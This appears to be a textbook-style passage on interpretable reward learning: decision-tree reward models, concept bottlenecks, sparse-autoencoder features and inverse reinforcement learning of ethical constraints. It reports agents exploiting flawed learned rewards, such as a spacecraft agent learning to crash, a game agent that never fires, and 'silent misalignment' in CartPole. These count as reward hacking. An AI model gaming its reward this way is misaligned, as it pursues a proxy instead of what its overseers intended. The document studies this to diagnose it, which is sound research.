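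The tree may not be responsible for these gains, because retraining the last layer gave the model new information from the HelpSteer2 ratings, and Li doesn't compare the tree with a weighted sum of the same five predictions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* includes a similar control. It trains a linear model on the same inputs and pairs as its boosted trees, which separates the benefit of flexible trees from the benefit of training on pairs. Li's study is a blog report that promised a fuller technical report, and it covers models of the GPT-4o generation.

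Making the tree readable also has drawbacks. The root test separates pairs of responses whose predicted helpfulness differs by more than about 0.03 from near-ties, which go to other tests. The kidney rule has the same structure, which could produce cycles among three responses. Li doesn't report checking for them. The tree also can only compare two responses, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a score for each response on its own.

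Most later studies still aim for a readable account of preferences, but they change the source of the attributes, and many weight the attributes instead of arranging them in a tree.

### Where the attributes of a text come from

A paragraph of text has no ready-made list of features, unlike a kidney patient's record, which contains details such as age and test results. Li relied on people's ratings, which are expensive and cover only the attributes somebody thought of in advance.

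A concept bottleneck reduces the amount of rating needed. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to score each response on ten named concepts, including honesty, safety and readability. A second network sets the weight of each concept according to the prompt, so safety can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The response affects the reward only through these ten scores, which form the bottleneck, so a reader can see which concepts raised or lowered the reward. A comparison tree could use the same scores.

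The labels that define the concepts came from GPT-4o, which compared pairs of responses on each concept and labeled the better one. "Honesty" in the model therefore means what GPT-4o labels as honest. To limit the number of labels needed, the program selected those expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. It learned the concepts faster this way than with randomly chosen labels, but predicted preferences with about the same accuracy.

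A sparse autoencoder can find attributes that nobody named beforehand. It is a network that expresses a language model's internal representation of a text as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature tends to activate on a particular kind of content, and a person or another language model labels it based on texts that activate it. In *SparseRM* (2025), the features that best distinguished true from false answers had labels such as "negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks".

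*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applied this approach to six datasets used to train language models. In each one, 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of what an uninterpretable model could predict about people's choices. Some concepts would have been hard to guess. For example, raters tended to mark down responses that expressed uncertainty or asked a follow-up question, so a system trained on their choices could learn to sound overconfident. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extended the work to seven datasets and distinguished the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If every response in a dataset is polite, for example, researchers can't tell from the choices whether raters care about politeness.

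*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, by Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, uses a language model to name the concepts that separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, instead of working from the internal representation. It then estimates how much each concept matters with an interpretable regression. The concepts are easy to understand, but the method can only find differences that the language model detects and describes.

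All these methods have trouble when attributes are correlated. If the longer response is also the more accurate one in nine pairs out of ten, a tree can split on either length or accuracy and predict the person's choices almost equally well. Pairs that differ in only one of these attributes would show which one affects the person's choices, and researchers can create them by lengthening a response without adding any facts.

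The labels can mislead too. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports a feature that GPT-4o described as corresponding to "ethical considerations" such as privacy and respect, and that is associated with responses people prefer. GPT-4o based the description on texts that activate the feature. A response that talks about privacy may activate it as strongly as one that protects somebody's privacy, so a tree with this feature at its root could reflect a preference for ethical language rather than ethical conduct.

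## Reward functions in the form of decision trees

A reward tree assigns a numerical reward to each moment of someone's behaviour, but a person who prefers one drive across town to another has judged each drive as a whole. To grow a reward tree from such pairwise comparisons, a program must therefore work out which moments made the preferred drive better, a step that comparison trees don't require, as well as which tests identify those moments.

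Tom Bewley and Freddy Lecue solve this problem in stages in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. Each test in their trees compares a named feature with a threshold. Akansha Kalra and Daniel Brown instead train the whole tree at once, like a neural network. Their method can work directly from images, but its tests are harder to read.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

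*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined the staged method. The program first estimates a return, or total reward, for each trajectory, ignoring the steps. It picks the returns that make the recorded comparisons most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Because each trajectory gets a single number, the method can't represent cyclic choices like those of the kidney rule.

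The program then shifts and rescales the returns so that they are all positive or all negative. The sign matters when an agent can affect how long a task lasts, because the agent gains by prolonging the task if every step has a positive reward and by finishing early if every step has a negative one.

Next, the program shares each return equally among the trajectory's steps. The reward of a leaf is the average share of all the steps that fall into it:

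$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,\dfrac{g_i}{T_i}}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Here $g_i$ is the estimated return of trajectory $i$, $T_i$ is its number of steps, and $n_{il}$ is how many of those steps fall into leaf $l$.

Suppose a man prefers one four-minute walk to another, and the program estimates their returns as 3 and 0. On the first walk he spent three minutes beside a river and one on a main road. On the second he spent one minute beside the river and three on the road. Each minute of the first walk gets a share of 3/4, or 0.75, and each minute of the second gets 0. If the tree's only test is whether he is beside the river, the leaf rewards are

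$$r_{\text{river}} = \frac{3 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 0}{4} = 0.5625, \qquad r_{\text{road}} = \frac{1 \times 0.75 + 3 \times 0}{4} = 0.1875$$

Adding up the rewards for each minute gives the first walk 1.875 and the second 1.125, so the tree predicts his choice correctly. But the gap between the walks has shrunk from 3 to 0.75, because each leaf mixes minutes from both. The reward for the road is positive only because the program made all the returns positive or zero, so it doesn't show that he likes the road. The meaningful comparison is with the river, which has a higher reward.

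Equal sharing is a crude way to assign credit. If the man only cared about an ice-cream kiosk at the end of the river path, every minute by the river would still get part of the credit for the ice cream. But Bewley and Lecue found equal sharing more robust than several more sophisticated rules. The problem disappears when people choose between single options, such as two flats, because each trajectory then has only one step. A leaf's reward is then the average estimated value of the options in it.

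### Growing and pruning a reward tree

The tree starts as a single leaf. In the example, every minute then has a reward of 0.375 and both walks total 1.5, a tie that the program counts as a wrong prediction. The program tries splitting every leaf on every feature at every useful threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted comparisons. The river test reduces the errors from one to zero, so the tree stops growing. With more data, it stops when no single split reduces the errors or when it reaches a size limit, which was 100 leaves in the experiments.

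Bewley and Lecue originally chose splits by variance, as ordinary regression trees do. This is much faster, but it groups steps with similar shares of credit, which is only loosely related to predicting comparisons. Bewley and colleagues also tried choosing splits by the logarithmic penalty, which accounts for the strength of each prediction, but this was far slower and tended to overfit.

Pruning then removes one split at a time, always the one whose removal leaves the fewest errors, until only the root remains. From this series, the program keeps the tree with the lowest sum of errors and a small penalty for each leaf. Removing a split can improve the predictions, because splitting a leaf or merging two changes the totals of every trajectory that passes through them.

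In most of the experiments, an artificial agent learns from the tree while the comparisons are still coming in:

1. The agent attempts the task once, which adds a new trajectory to the collection.
2. A person, or a program standing in for one, compares it with some of the earlier trajectories.
3. The program estimates the returns again and updates the tree.
4. The agent uses the updated tree as its reward function for the next attempt.

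At each update, the original program extended its existing tree, which locked in poor early splits. The refined version instead grows a new tree from a single leaf.

### Learning to fly a simulated jet

Bewley and colleagues evaluated the refined method on three tasks in a simple flight simulator. In Follow, the agent joins another aircraft flying in a straight line. In Chase, it pursues an aircraft that turns at random, and in Land, it approaches a runway. The program could build the tree's tests from 30 features, including distance, altitude and roll.

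The comparisons were synthetic, meaning that a program with a known reward function made them instead of a person. For Chase, that reward function was

$$-\left(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{aiming error} + 5 \times \text{roll} + 100 \text{ if altitude is below } 50\right)$$

where the aiming error is the angle between the aircraft's nose and its target. A perfect tree would have to recover both the ideal distance of 20 and the altitude limit of 50 from comparisons alone.

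Each run used 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories, and the researchers ran each method 10 times on each task. They measured success by a regret ratio:

$$\text{regret ratio} = \frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

Every $G$ is a return under the true reward function. One agent acts on the true reward function, one on the learned reward function, and one at random. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward function works as well as the true one, and 1 means the agent using it does no better than chance. The table gives the median of the 10 runs.

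| Task | Neural network | Tree grown on prediction errors | Tree grown on variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Splitting by prediction error worked better than splitting by variance on every task, but neural networks worked better still. The negative ratio means that agents using the network scored slightly higher on the true reward function than agents using that function directly. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may guide the agent better along the way. The best of the 10 error-based trees for Chase also had a negative ratio (−0.011).

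The disadvantage of using a tree was largest on Follow, where the true reward is a plain weighted sum. This is probably because a tree assigns one number to everything in a leaf, so it can only approximate a steady slope with a series of steps. The disadvantage was smallest on Land, which has the most complicated reward function of the three, with several sudden penalties. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the disadvantage generally shrinks as the true reward gets more complicated, but say that this needs more experiments.

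On Follow and Land, the error-based trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks did, but the agents that used them flew worse. Predicting a comparison only requires ranking two flights by their total reward. A tree can do this correctly while assigning the wrong rewards to individual moments, and the agent uses those rewards to choose its actions. A reward function that predicts someone's choices well may therefore still be a poor guide to action.

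The results barely changed when the researchers used only a quarter of the comparisons. About 20% of the comparisons could be wrong before performance dropped much. However, the program made its mistakes according to the noisy-choice model, so it mostly erred when comparing flights of similar quality, where a mistake does the least harm. The researchers also tested a systematic bias by having the program give less weight to the early part of each flight, and both trees and networks still performed fairly well.

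The agents in these experiments planned ahead with a model of how the aircraft moves, and needed 200 attempts. On Follow, a standard agent without such a model needed about 50,000 attempts and nine hours to do as well. A person supplying the comparisons would have spent most of those nine hours waiting.

### Reading the Chase tree

The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves. It contained a test for altitude below 50 and gave a low reward to anything that failed it. The agent using this tree broke the altitude limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree did not capture the ideal distance of 20. The lowest distance threshold in its tests was 43.3, so no distance test distinguished flying 20 units behind the target from flying 2 units behind it. Bewley and colleagues think the data may have contained too few comparisons that depended on this difference.

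The tree also penalised moving away from the target, a penalty that doesn't appear in the true reward function. This could be a useful hint for the agent, but a reader who took the tree as a description of what the "pilot" wanted would infer a preference that didn't exist. As with potential shaping, a reward can encourage the right behaviour without showing what the person values.

A reader can trace each number back to the comparisons. The low-altitude leaf, for example, contained 30 steps from four flights. The data included 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this leaf and one that entered the neighbouring leaf for higher altitudes. The flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf won all 49, which strongly supports the altitude penalty.

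The same tracing exposed a bad leaf containing a single step from the eighth-best flight in the collection. The aircraft was more than 73 units from its target at that moment, but the step got an equal share of the credit for a good flight. This mistake would have been much harder to trace in a neural network.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presents the method as a way to capture the judgement of fast-jet pilots, who recognise good flying but often can't explain what makes it good. Although the full title ends with "from Human Feedback", no pilots took part, because the researchers considered it too costly and complicated to collect enough comparisons from them at this stage. The comparisons were synthetic and the regret ratios are the same as in the 2022 paper, so the study adds no independent evidence.

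### Comparisons made by people

Bewley and Lecue did collect comparisons from people for their original method, on four simpler tasks. These were balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, driving a small car to a goal, and crossing a maze to reach food while avoiding lava. Each task used about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of human time.

With synthetic comparisons, the method did well on all four. In one run on the maze, the food lay where both coordinates were at least 8, and the tree assigned its highest reward where they were at least 7.95 and 8.06.

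The researchers then surveyed 62 people, who compared another agent's prerecorded trajectories. Agents trained on the resulting trees did almost as well on the pendulum and the spacecraft as those trained on synthetic comparisons. The participants didn't know the true reward functions, so they must have had much the same idea of good performance as the tasks' designers.

The maze and car tests went wrong. In the maze, the tree gave a high reward to the whole upper third, so the agent went there but had no reason to continue to the food. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third continued to the food, so, as in the ice-cream kiosk example, the program couldn't determine whether people liked the upper third or the food.

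The car's tree is short enough to show in full. In the table, "corridor" means a narrow strip extending straight ahead of and behind the car's starting position.

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Within 1.16 of the goal | 0.61 |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | 0.05 |
| Farther away, outside the corridor | −0.46 on one side, −0.57 on the other |
| Farther away, in the corridor, facing away from the goal | 0.15 or 0.25, depending on the angle |
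| Farther away, in the corridor, roughly facing the goal | −0.05 |
| Farther away, in the corridor, with the goal off to one particular side | −0.41 |

The first two rows make sense, but the rest reward the car for driving straight ahead with the goal behind it. The car always started facing right, which made goals on the right easier to reach. Most of the successful recordings therefore showed it driving straight ahead, and staying in the corridor got part of the credit for reaching the goal.

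The total rewards show how much this matters. In one late attempt, the car spent 104 of its 200 steps within 1.16 of the goal and earned about 63. In another, it spent all 200 steps in the leaf worth 0.25, with the goal behind it, and earned about 51. The tree's rewards placed both attempts in the top 10%. Someone who read the tree before training could have predicted this failure, but the researchers used it to diagnose the failure afterwards.

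For the maze and the spacecraft, one more participant compared trajectories while the agent was still learning. The researchers first stopped collecting comparisons after 100 attempts. The agents' reward from the tree kept rising, but they got worse at the real task. The spacecraft's tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, so the agent learned to crash.

When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the person had time to see the bad landings and rate them lower. The new tree penalised falling faster than 0.55, and the agent landed softly. The evidence comes from one person and one successful run per task, but it shows an advantage of asking for comparisons during training, which is that the agent's attempts to exploit the tree provide the examples needed to correct it.

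### Trees trained like neural networks

A staged tree needs someone to supply its features. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) wanted a reward tree that could work from raw images, where a single pixel means little.

Their trees use soft tests, like those in POETREE, which send an input left with some probability and right with the rest. The reward is the average of all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one:

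$$r(x) = \sum_{\ell} P_{\ell}(x)\, q_{\ell}$$

where $P_{\ell}(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ reaches leaf $\ell$, and $q_{\ell}$ is that leaf's reward.

Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. For a class leaf, the user lists the possible rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the program learns a probability for each. For an interpolation leaf, the user gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the program learns a point between them.

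The program fits the tree to comparisons of trajectories using the Bradley-Terry model, adjusting all the tests and leaves together to reduce cross-entropy, a logarithmic penalty. It therefore doesn't need separate stages or have to divide the credit equally first.

However, a reader can't trace a soft reward to one leaf, because every leaf contributes. Kalra and Brown therefore also tested a hard version, which uses only the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Suppose a tree has one test and two leaves, worth 0.9 and 0.1. An input with a 70% chance of reaching the first leaf has a soft reward of $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ and a hard reward of 0.9. The hard reward is easy to explain, but the program fitted the soft reward to the comparisons.

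### A good policy from the wrong reward

CartPole is a standard test in which a cart moves along a track and must keep a pole balanced on top. In Kalra and Brown's version, the true reward is 1 for every step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. A program used this rule to compare trajectories produced by an agent acting at random. The agent's pole usually fell long before the cart could get near the end of the track.

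The learned tree had three tests and used only the pole's angle and the cart's position as inputs. Kalra and Brown plotted how each test responds to every combination of the two. The tests depended mostly on the angle, and none marked the limits of the track, so the tree rewarded an upright pole wherever the cart was.

They then trained agents on the tree, on a neural network fitted to the same data, and on the true reward. The table shows the average score out of 200, over 10 runs.

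| Reward function | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts near the edge of the allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tree, hard | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Reward tree, soft | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

With the hard tree, the agent scored perfectly from a normal start, so an ordinary test would have found no fault. Near the edge, the agents balanced the pole but didn't stay within the limits. The neural network had the same fault, and its higher average there comes from a few runs. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the agent does the right thing for the wrong reason, and this shows only when conditions change.

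The cause is the same as for the woman who turns left only when she is about to cross the flower bed. The data hardly ever showed the cart's position making a difference, so no method could have learned its importance from these comparisons. The tree makes it possible to notice the gap before training an agent. With the network, the researchers had to train agents first and then try unusual starting positions.

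It helped that Kalra and Brown had written the true reward function and knew that the random trajectories were biased. Someone studying a real person's preferences would have to notice that a test was missing without knowing what the complete tree should contain. The plots were also easy to read because the tree had only two inputs.

### Handwritten digits and Atari games

The next experiments used grids in which every square showed a handwritten digit, whose value was the reward for being there. The program received only the images and comparisons between paths. The table gives the agents' average return over 100 grids, as a percentage of the best possible return.

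| Reward function | 5 × 5 grid, digits 0–3 | 10 × 10 grid, digits 0–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with class leaves, soft or hard | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Tree with interpolation leaves, soft | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Tree with interpolation leaves, hard | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| Neural network | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Random actions | 7.6% | 7.9% |

Interpolation leaves worked much better than class leaves, even though the user has to supply less information. On the small grid, the hard version of the tree with class leaves only gave rewards of 0 or 3.

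The small tree with interpolation leaves was readable. Kalra and Brown switched each pixel on and off and recorded how this changed the probability of going left. One test separated 0s and 3s from 1s and 2s. Another distinguished 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke in the middle of a 1. The tree for ten digits had 15 tests. Kalra and Brown could see some patterns in it but found it hard to work out exactly how it sorted the images.

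The hard version of the larger tree was also much less accurate than the soft version. On comparisons not used in training, the soft version was right 90.8% of the time, the hard version 81.8%, and the neural network 92.4%. The agents' returns fell by less, which again suggests that predicting comparisons and guiding actions are different tasks.

Atari games were the hardest test. The researchers used an existing set of comparisons from Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. They tested their trees against T-REX, an earlier method that uses a neural network as its reward function. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

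| Reward function | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 12.8 | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard | 16.6 | 64.1 |
| Balanced tree, soft | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Balanced tree, hard | 15.0 | 7.6 |
| T-REX | 48.9 | 254.9 |

Kalra and Brown found that their first trees contained leaves that no frame ever reached. In Breakout, two of the three tests sent every frame the same way, so only the third distinguished between frames. They trained the trees again with a penalty that encouraged each test to send about half of the frames each way. The resulting balanced trees did better in Breakout but worse in Beam Rider. Even the best tree performed well below T-REX in both games.

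To interpret each test, the researchers looked at the frames it was most and least likely to send to the left branch. The Breakout tree rewarded frames with many bricks missing but showed no sign of detecting the moment when the ball hits a brick, which is what earns points. Missing bricks are a good proxy for hits in normal play, because bricks disappear only when the ball hits them.

The Beam Rider tree had a more damaging fault. It gave a high reward when a shot seemed about to hit an enemy and a reward of 0 once the shot hit. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy is destroyed and when the player loses a life, and the program had apparently linked the flash with losing a life. Agents trained on this tree moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without ever firing. Agents trained on T-REX did the same, so the network probably had a similar fault. Kalra and Brown could find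 the tree's fault before training any agents.

### Rewards that are easy to read and rewards that are easy to learn from

With a hard reward, the agent may get no sign that it is improving. In the earlier example with leaves worth 0.9 and 0.1, suppose an agent's actions raise the chance of reaching the better leaf from 20% to 45%. The soft reward rises from 0.26 to 0.46, so the agent can tell that it is improving. The hard reward stays at 0.1 until the chance passes 50%, then jumps to 0.9. An agent that never passes 50% doesn't learn that a higher reward is possible.

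Kalra and Brown suspect that this explains the weaker results for hard rewards on complex tasks. Their evidence is mixed. Hard rewards did slightly better in CartPole and in the first version of Breakout, but the best tree in each Atari game was soft, and a reader can't trace a soft reward to a few yes-or-no decisions.

To study preferences, though, a researcher could train the agent on the soft tree and use the hard tree to explain the person's choices. But the two trees are different reward functions. On the ten-digit grid, the hard tree would have gotten twice as many comparisons wrong as the soft tree it was meant to explain.

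Bewley and Lecue's trees don't have this problem, because the agent uses exactly the numbers the reader sees. The trade-off is worse performance in the flight tasks, where the regret ratio was 0.04 to 0.12 higher than for a neural network. The two methods also differ in other ways.

| | Staged trees | Differentiable trees |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Named features chosen by people | A few measurements, or raw images |
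| Each test | One feature and one threshold | A weighted combination of all the inputs, with an extra image-processing layer for Atari |
| Fitting | Separate stages, with credit shared equally among steps | All parts together |
| Typical size in the experiments | About 20 leaves in the flight tasks | 4 to 16 leaves |
| Performance | Somewhat below neural networks in the flight tasks | Close to neural networks on simple tasks, well below on Atari |

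These results don't show which method is more accurate, because Kalra and Brown's main experiments compare their trees with neural networks, not staged trees. For most questions about human preferences, the staged method seems better, because researchers can usually describe the options with named features. Bewley and colleagues chose single-feature tests in their work on pilots because rules that combine many features are far harder to interpret. Even the hard version of a differentiable tree combines every input in each test, so choosing one leaf makes the path readable but not the tests along it.

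Kalra and Brown propose training a tree to imitate a neural reward model that is already known to cause problems, and using the tree to inspect the model. They also suggest extending the method to the reward models used for language models. In 2025, Laguna and colleagues built a readable reward model for language models using a weighted sum of named concepts instead of a tree.

### What a readable tree can hide

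A tree shows which features determine the reward, but not whether the person cares about them. The corridor, the missing bricks and the yellow flash all appeared in the data alongside something that mattered. A reader can recognise a strange test, such as a reward for facing away from the goal, but a plausible one is more likely to mislead. If the commuter's reward tree gave a high reward to journeys that start before eight o'clock, she might like early mornings, or she might only like the empty roads. Finding out which requires comparisons that separate the two, as it does with the length and accuracy of a response.

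The tests may also depend on accidents in the data. The 30 flight features included overall distance, horizontal distance and the change in horizontal distance, which usually move together. A few different comparisons could lead the program to split on one instead of another, which would then change every later split. In one of Bewley and Lecue's maze runs, the program split a leaf, merged it again and then split it at a different threshold within three updates. The trees usually changed less as comparisons accumulated, partly because each new batch was a smaller share of the data. But this doesn't show that a fresh set of comparisons from the same person would produce the same tree. Growing many trees from reshuffled data, as Li did with comparison trees, is a better check.

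A leaf also gives a reward to every situation that passes its tests, including situations that never occurred in the data. The CartPole tree gave a high reward for an upright pole far outside the track, and nothing in the tree marked that region as a guess. For staged trees, the program can warn of weak evidence by reporting how many steps and comparisons support each leaf. This would have flagged the flight leaf, which only one step supported. Bewley and Lecue also calculate how much the shares of credit vary within a leaf. In the car's tree, the leaf that rewarded driving away from the goal had a reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.49, so the trajectories that passed through it ranged from very good to very bad.

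Their original program used this spread to choose the next question. It favoured pairs of trajectories with a high optimistic estimate of total reward, meaning the predicted reward plus an allowance for uncertainty. This directs questions towards behaviour whose reward the tree may overestimate. The program could only choose among existing trajectories, so it couldn't have chosen a question about a car approaching from an unusual direction if no recording showed one.

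Bewley and colleagues would eventually like to grow a separate tree for each pilot and use the differences to find biases and disagreements. The same idea could apply to any group of people whose preferences conflict. But if one pilot's tree starts with altitude and another's with distance, the pilots may not disagree, because trees grown from two sets of one pilot's comparisons could differ just as much. Each pilot would need to make enough comparisons for several trees, so that the researchers could see how much one pilot's trees vary before comparing them with another's.

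## Learning ethical preferences from how people act

A reward tree might show that a pilot keeps well clear of a village. She may be sparing the people who live there, protecting her licence or avoiding rough air, and the tree would look the same in each case. Every form of IRL has this limit, because it combines everything that influences a person into a single total without identifying which part is ethical. To separate that part, researchers have to add information that the actions don't contain.

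### The right reward function as a hidden fact

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) consider a machine that has to act before it knows what is right. They assume that one utility function (another name for a reward function) is the correct ethical one, and treat it as a hidden fact about the world. As in Bayesian IRL, the machine gives each candidate function a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which an agent can't observe everything about its situation and acts on its beliefs about it.

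Their first dilemma, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong (2015) and is deliberately absurd. A machine can bake someone a cake or kill three people, and it assigns each a 50% probability of being the right thing to do. Baking is worth 1 if baking is right, killing is worth 3 if killing is right, and anything else is worth 0. The machine can also ask a person which is right.

Killing at once has an expected value of 1.5, and baking at once 0.5. Asking first and then doing the right thing is worth

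$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$$

minus a discount for the delay. The machine therefore asks, unless its discount factor is below 0.75.

Armstrong was worried about machines whose goal is a blend of the candidate functions, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose such a machine evaluates future outcomes using its current blend. Asking leads half the time to a cake, worth 0.5 under the blend, and half the time to a killing, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, so the machine does better by killing without asking, which is worth 1.5. In Abel and colleagues' version, the goal stays fixed and only the machine's estimate of it changes, so the machine gains nothing by avoiding the answer.

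The second dilemma, Burning Room, is closer to ordinary life. A robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and it doesn't know whether its owner values the object or the robot more. A longer route avoids the fire, but the object may not survive the delay. Asking the owner is useful only if there is a fire, because otherwise the answer wouldn't change what the robot should do.

Abel and colleagues suggest that probabilistic IRL could let a machine use demonstrations as evidence, alongside human feedback and plain language. But demonstrations are evidence about what is right only if people tend to do what is right, and the designer has to add that assumption. Without it, watching someone bake a cake shows only that she wanted to bake one. The designer also has to supply the candidate answers. A machine that considers only "cake" and "death" can't conclude that both are wrong,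 however many people it watches.

### Penalties that the task can't explain

Another approach starts with a known reward for the person's task. Any behaviour that the task doesn't explain may then come from a moral or social rule. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to infer soft constraints. Unlike hard constraints, which allow no exceptions, these are rules that people will break for a good enough reason. For example, a speed limit is a soft constraint for a driver who would exceed it on the way to a hospital.

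Their method splits the reward function into two parts:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{penalty}}$$

The program keeps the task reward fixed and uses maximum entropy IRL to fit the penalties. Penalties can apply to actions, places or features such as colour.

The penalties are in the same units as the task reward, so the trade-off is easy to see. In the test grids, a step up, down or sideways lowered the reward by 4, and breaking a constraint lowered it by 50. Ignoring chance, an agent that plans perfectly would take up to 12 extra steps to avoid breaking a constraint.

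Sometimes an analyst wants to know how likely it is that a constraint exists at all. Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty $p$ into a probability,

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p - \sigma)/\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the rewards vary across the environment. A penalty equal to $\sigma$ gives 50%, and one twice as large gives 73%. A penalty of zero still gives 27%, so the numbers work better for ranking possible constraints than as literal probabilities.

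The researchers tested the method on grids of 81 squares, using demonstrations generated by a program. They first compared it with Scobee and Sastry's (2020) earlier method, which infers only hard constraints and only works when the outcomes of actions are certain. When they treated every $\zeta$ of at least 0.6 as a hard constraint, the new method did as well or better at both avoiding false constraints and reproducing the demonstrated behaviour.

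For soft constraints, each random grid had six blue squares, six green squares and six individually penalised squares, and the start was at least eight moves from the goal. The researchers drew 10 sets of 100 demonstrations. They counted a false positive when the program's probability for a constraint that didn't exist was too high by more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, there were almost no false positives, even with few demonstrations and 10% of moves going wrong at random.

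The test did not count missed constraints, because demonstrators who never go near a forbidden square leave no evidence about it. This is reasonable for testing the algorithm, but the missing evidence matters for ethics. A cashier who works in front of a camera all day provides no evidence about whether she would steal if nobody were watching.

In a final test, the program learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid and carried them over to a new layout, where it received 50 more. Across 50 random grids, it learned faster and earned more reward than a program that started from scratch. However, the first program had also seen twice as many demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from just giving the second program more demonstrations on the new grid.

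Earlier systems made the learned ethics harder to inspect or reuse. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) taught a program to play Pac-Man while treating eating the ghosts as wrong. They used IRL to learn an ethical reward function, and a second program decided when to follow it and when to play for points. Glazier and colleagues object that nobody can extract the constraints from such a system or move them to another setting. They also criticise a 2018 method by Wu and Lin that adjusts the reward for an action according to how often people take it. They expect this method to find many constraints that aren't real, which makes sense because people often do things they aren't obliged to do.

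The penalties inferred from people's behavior aren't necessarily ethical. A driver who slows down outside a school may care about the children, fear a fine or want to protect his car's suspension from the speed bumps. If the task reward covers only travel time, all of these motives go into the same penalty. Any error in the task reward goes into it too. For example, if the analyst underestimates how much the driver enjoys a quiet street, the program will wrongly infer a constraint against busy ones.

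### Separating what a value means from how much it matters

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) ask people to name the relevant values before learning begins. The program must then learn what each value means in a particular setting, which they call value grounding, and how much weight a person gives it. These weights make up the person's value system.

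In the running example, a driver can go through the city centre or take the motorway. The city route is quicker but burns more fuel in traffic. Efficiency and sustainability scores are negative because both measure drawbacks of a route.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

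This driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, but she takes the motorway, the slower route, because it saves so much fuel. She would drive through the city only if she cared more than about 2.7 times as much about efficiency. From one motorway trip, we can therefore infer that the ratio is probably below 2.7, but not how far below.

The weights can be interpreted only alongside the scales of the scores. If an analyst converts the efficiency scores from hours to minutes, they become −108 and −126. With the same weights, the totals are −218 for the city and about −253 for the motorway, so the driver now appears to prefer the city.

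To apply this to sequences of actions, the researchers use a multi-objective decision process. An ordinary decision process gives each action one reward, whereas this one gives each action a separate reward for every value. A person's own reward function is a weighted sum of these:

$$R_{\text{person}}(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + w_2 R_2(s,a) + \dots + w_m R_m(s,a)$$

The rewards $R_1$ to $R_m$ are the same for everyone, but each person weights them differently. No weight may be negative, so nobody in the model dislikes a value for its own sake.

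### Comparisons for the meaning, demonstrations for the weights

The first stage learns the separate rewards from pairwise comparisons. Experts say which of two trajectories better fits a given value, such as professionalism, regardless of which they would personally choose. Demonstrations would be less useful, because watching someone always pick the most professional of three actions doesn't show how the other two compare.

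Each comparison also has to show how large the difference is. In the route example, a plain ordering records only that the city is more efficient and the motorway more sustainable. A program could fit that ordering with an efficiency gap of 0.8 and a sustainability gap of 0.3, when the true gaps are 0.3 and 0.8. It would then predict that the driver takes the city route. The method therefore labels each pair with a number between 0 and 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula calculates from how well each trajectory fits the value. Here the number measures the size of the difference, not a probability. When people can't supply such exact labels, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale. Ratings of 4 and 2 would give a label of 0.88.

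A neural network then learns a reward for each value by matching these labels. The researchers prove that, if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories and the training succeeds completely, each learned total differs from the true one only by a harmless constant. Each value's scale is therefore preserved, whereas stretching one scale and not another would change what the weights mean. If the true reward is a weighted sum of n known features, comparisons among n + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough in theory.

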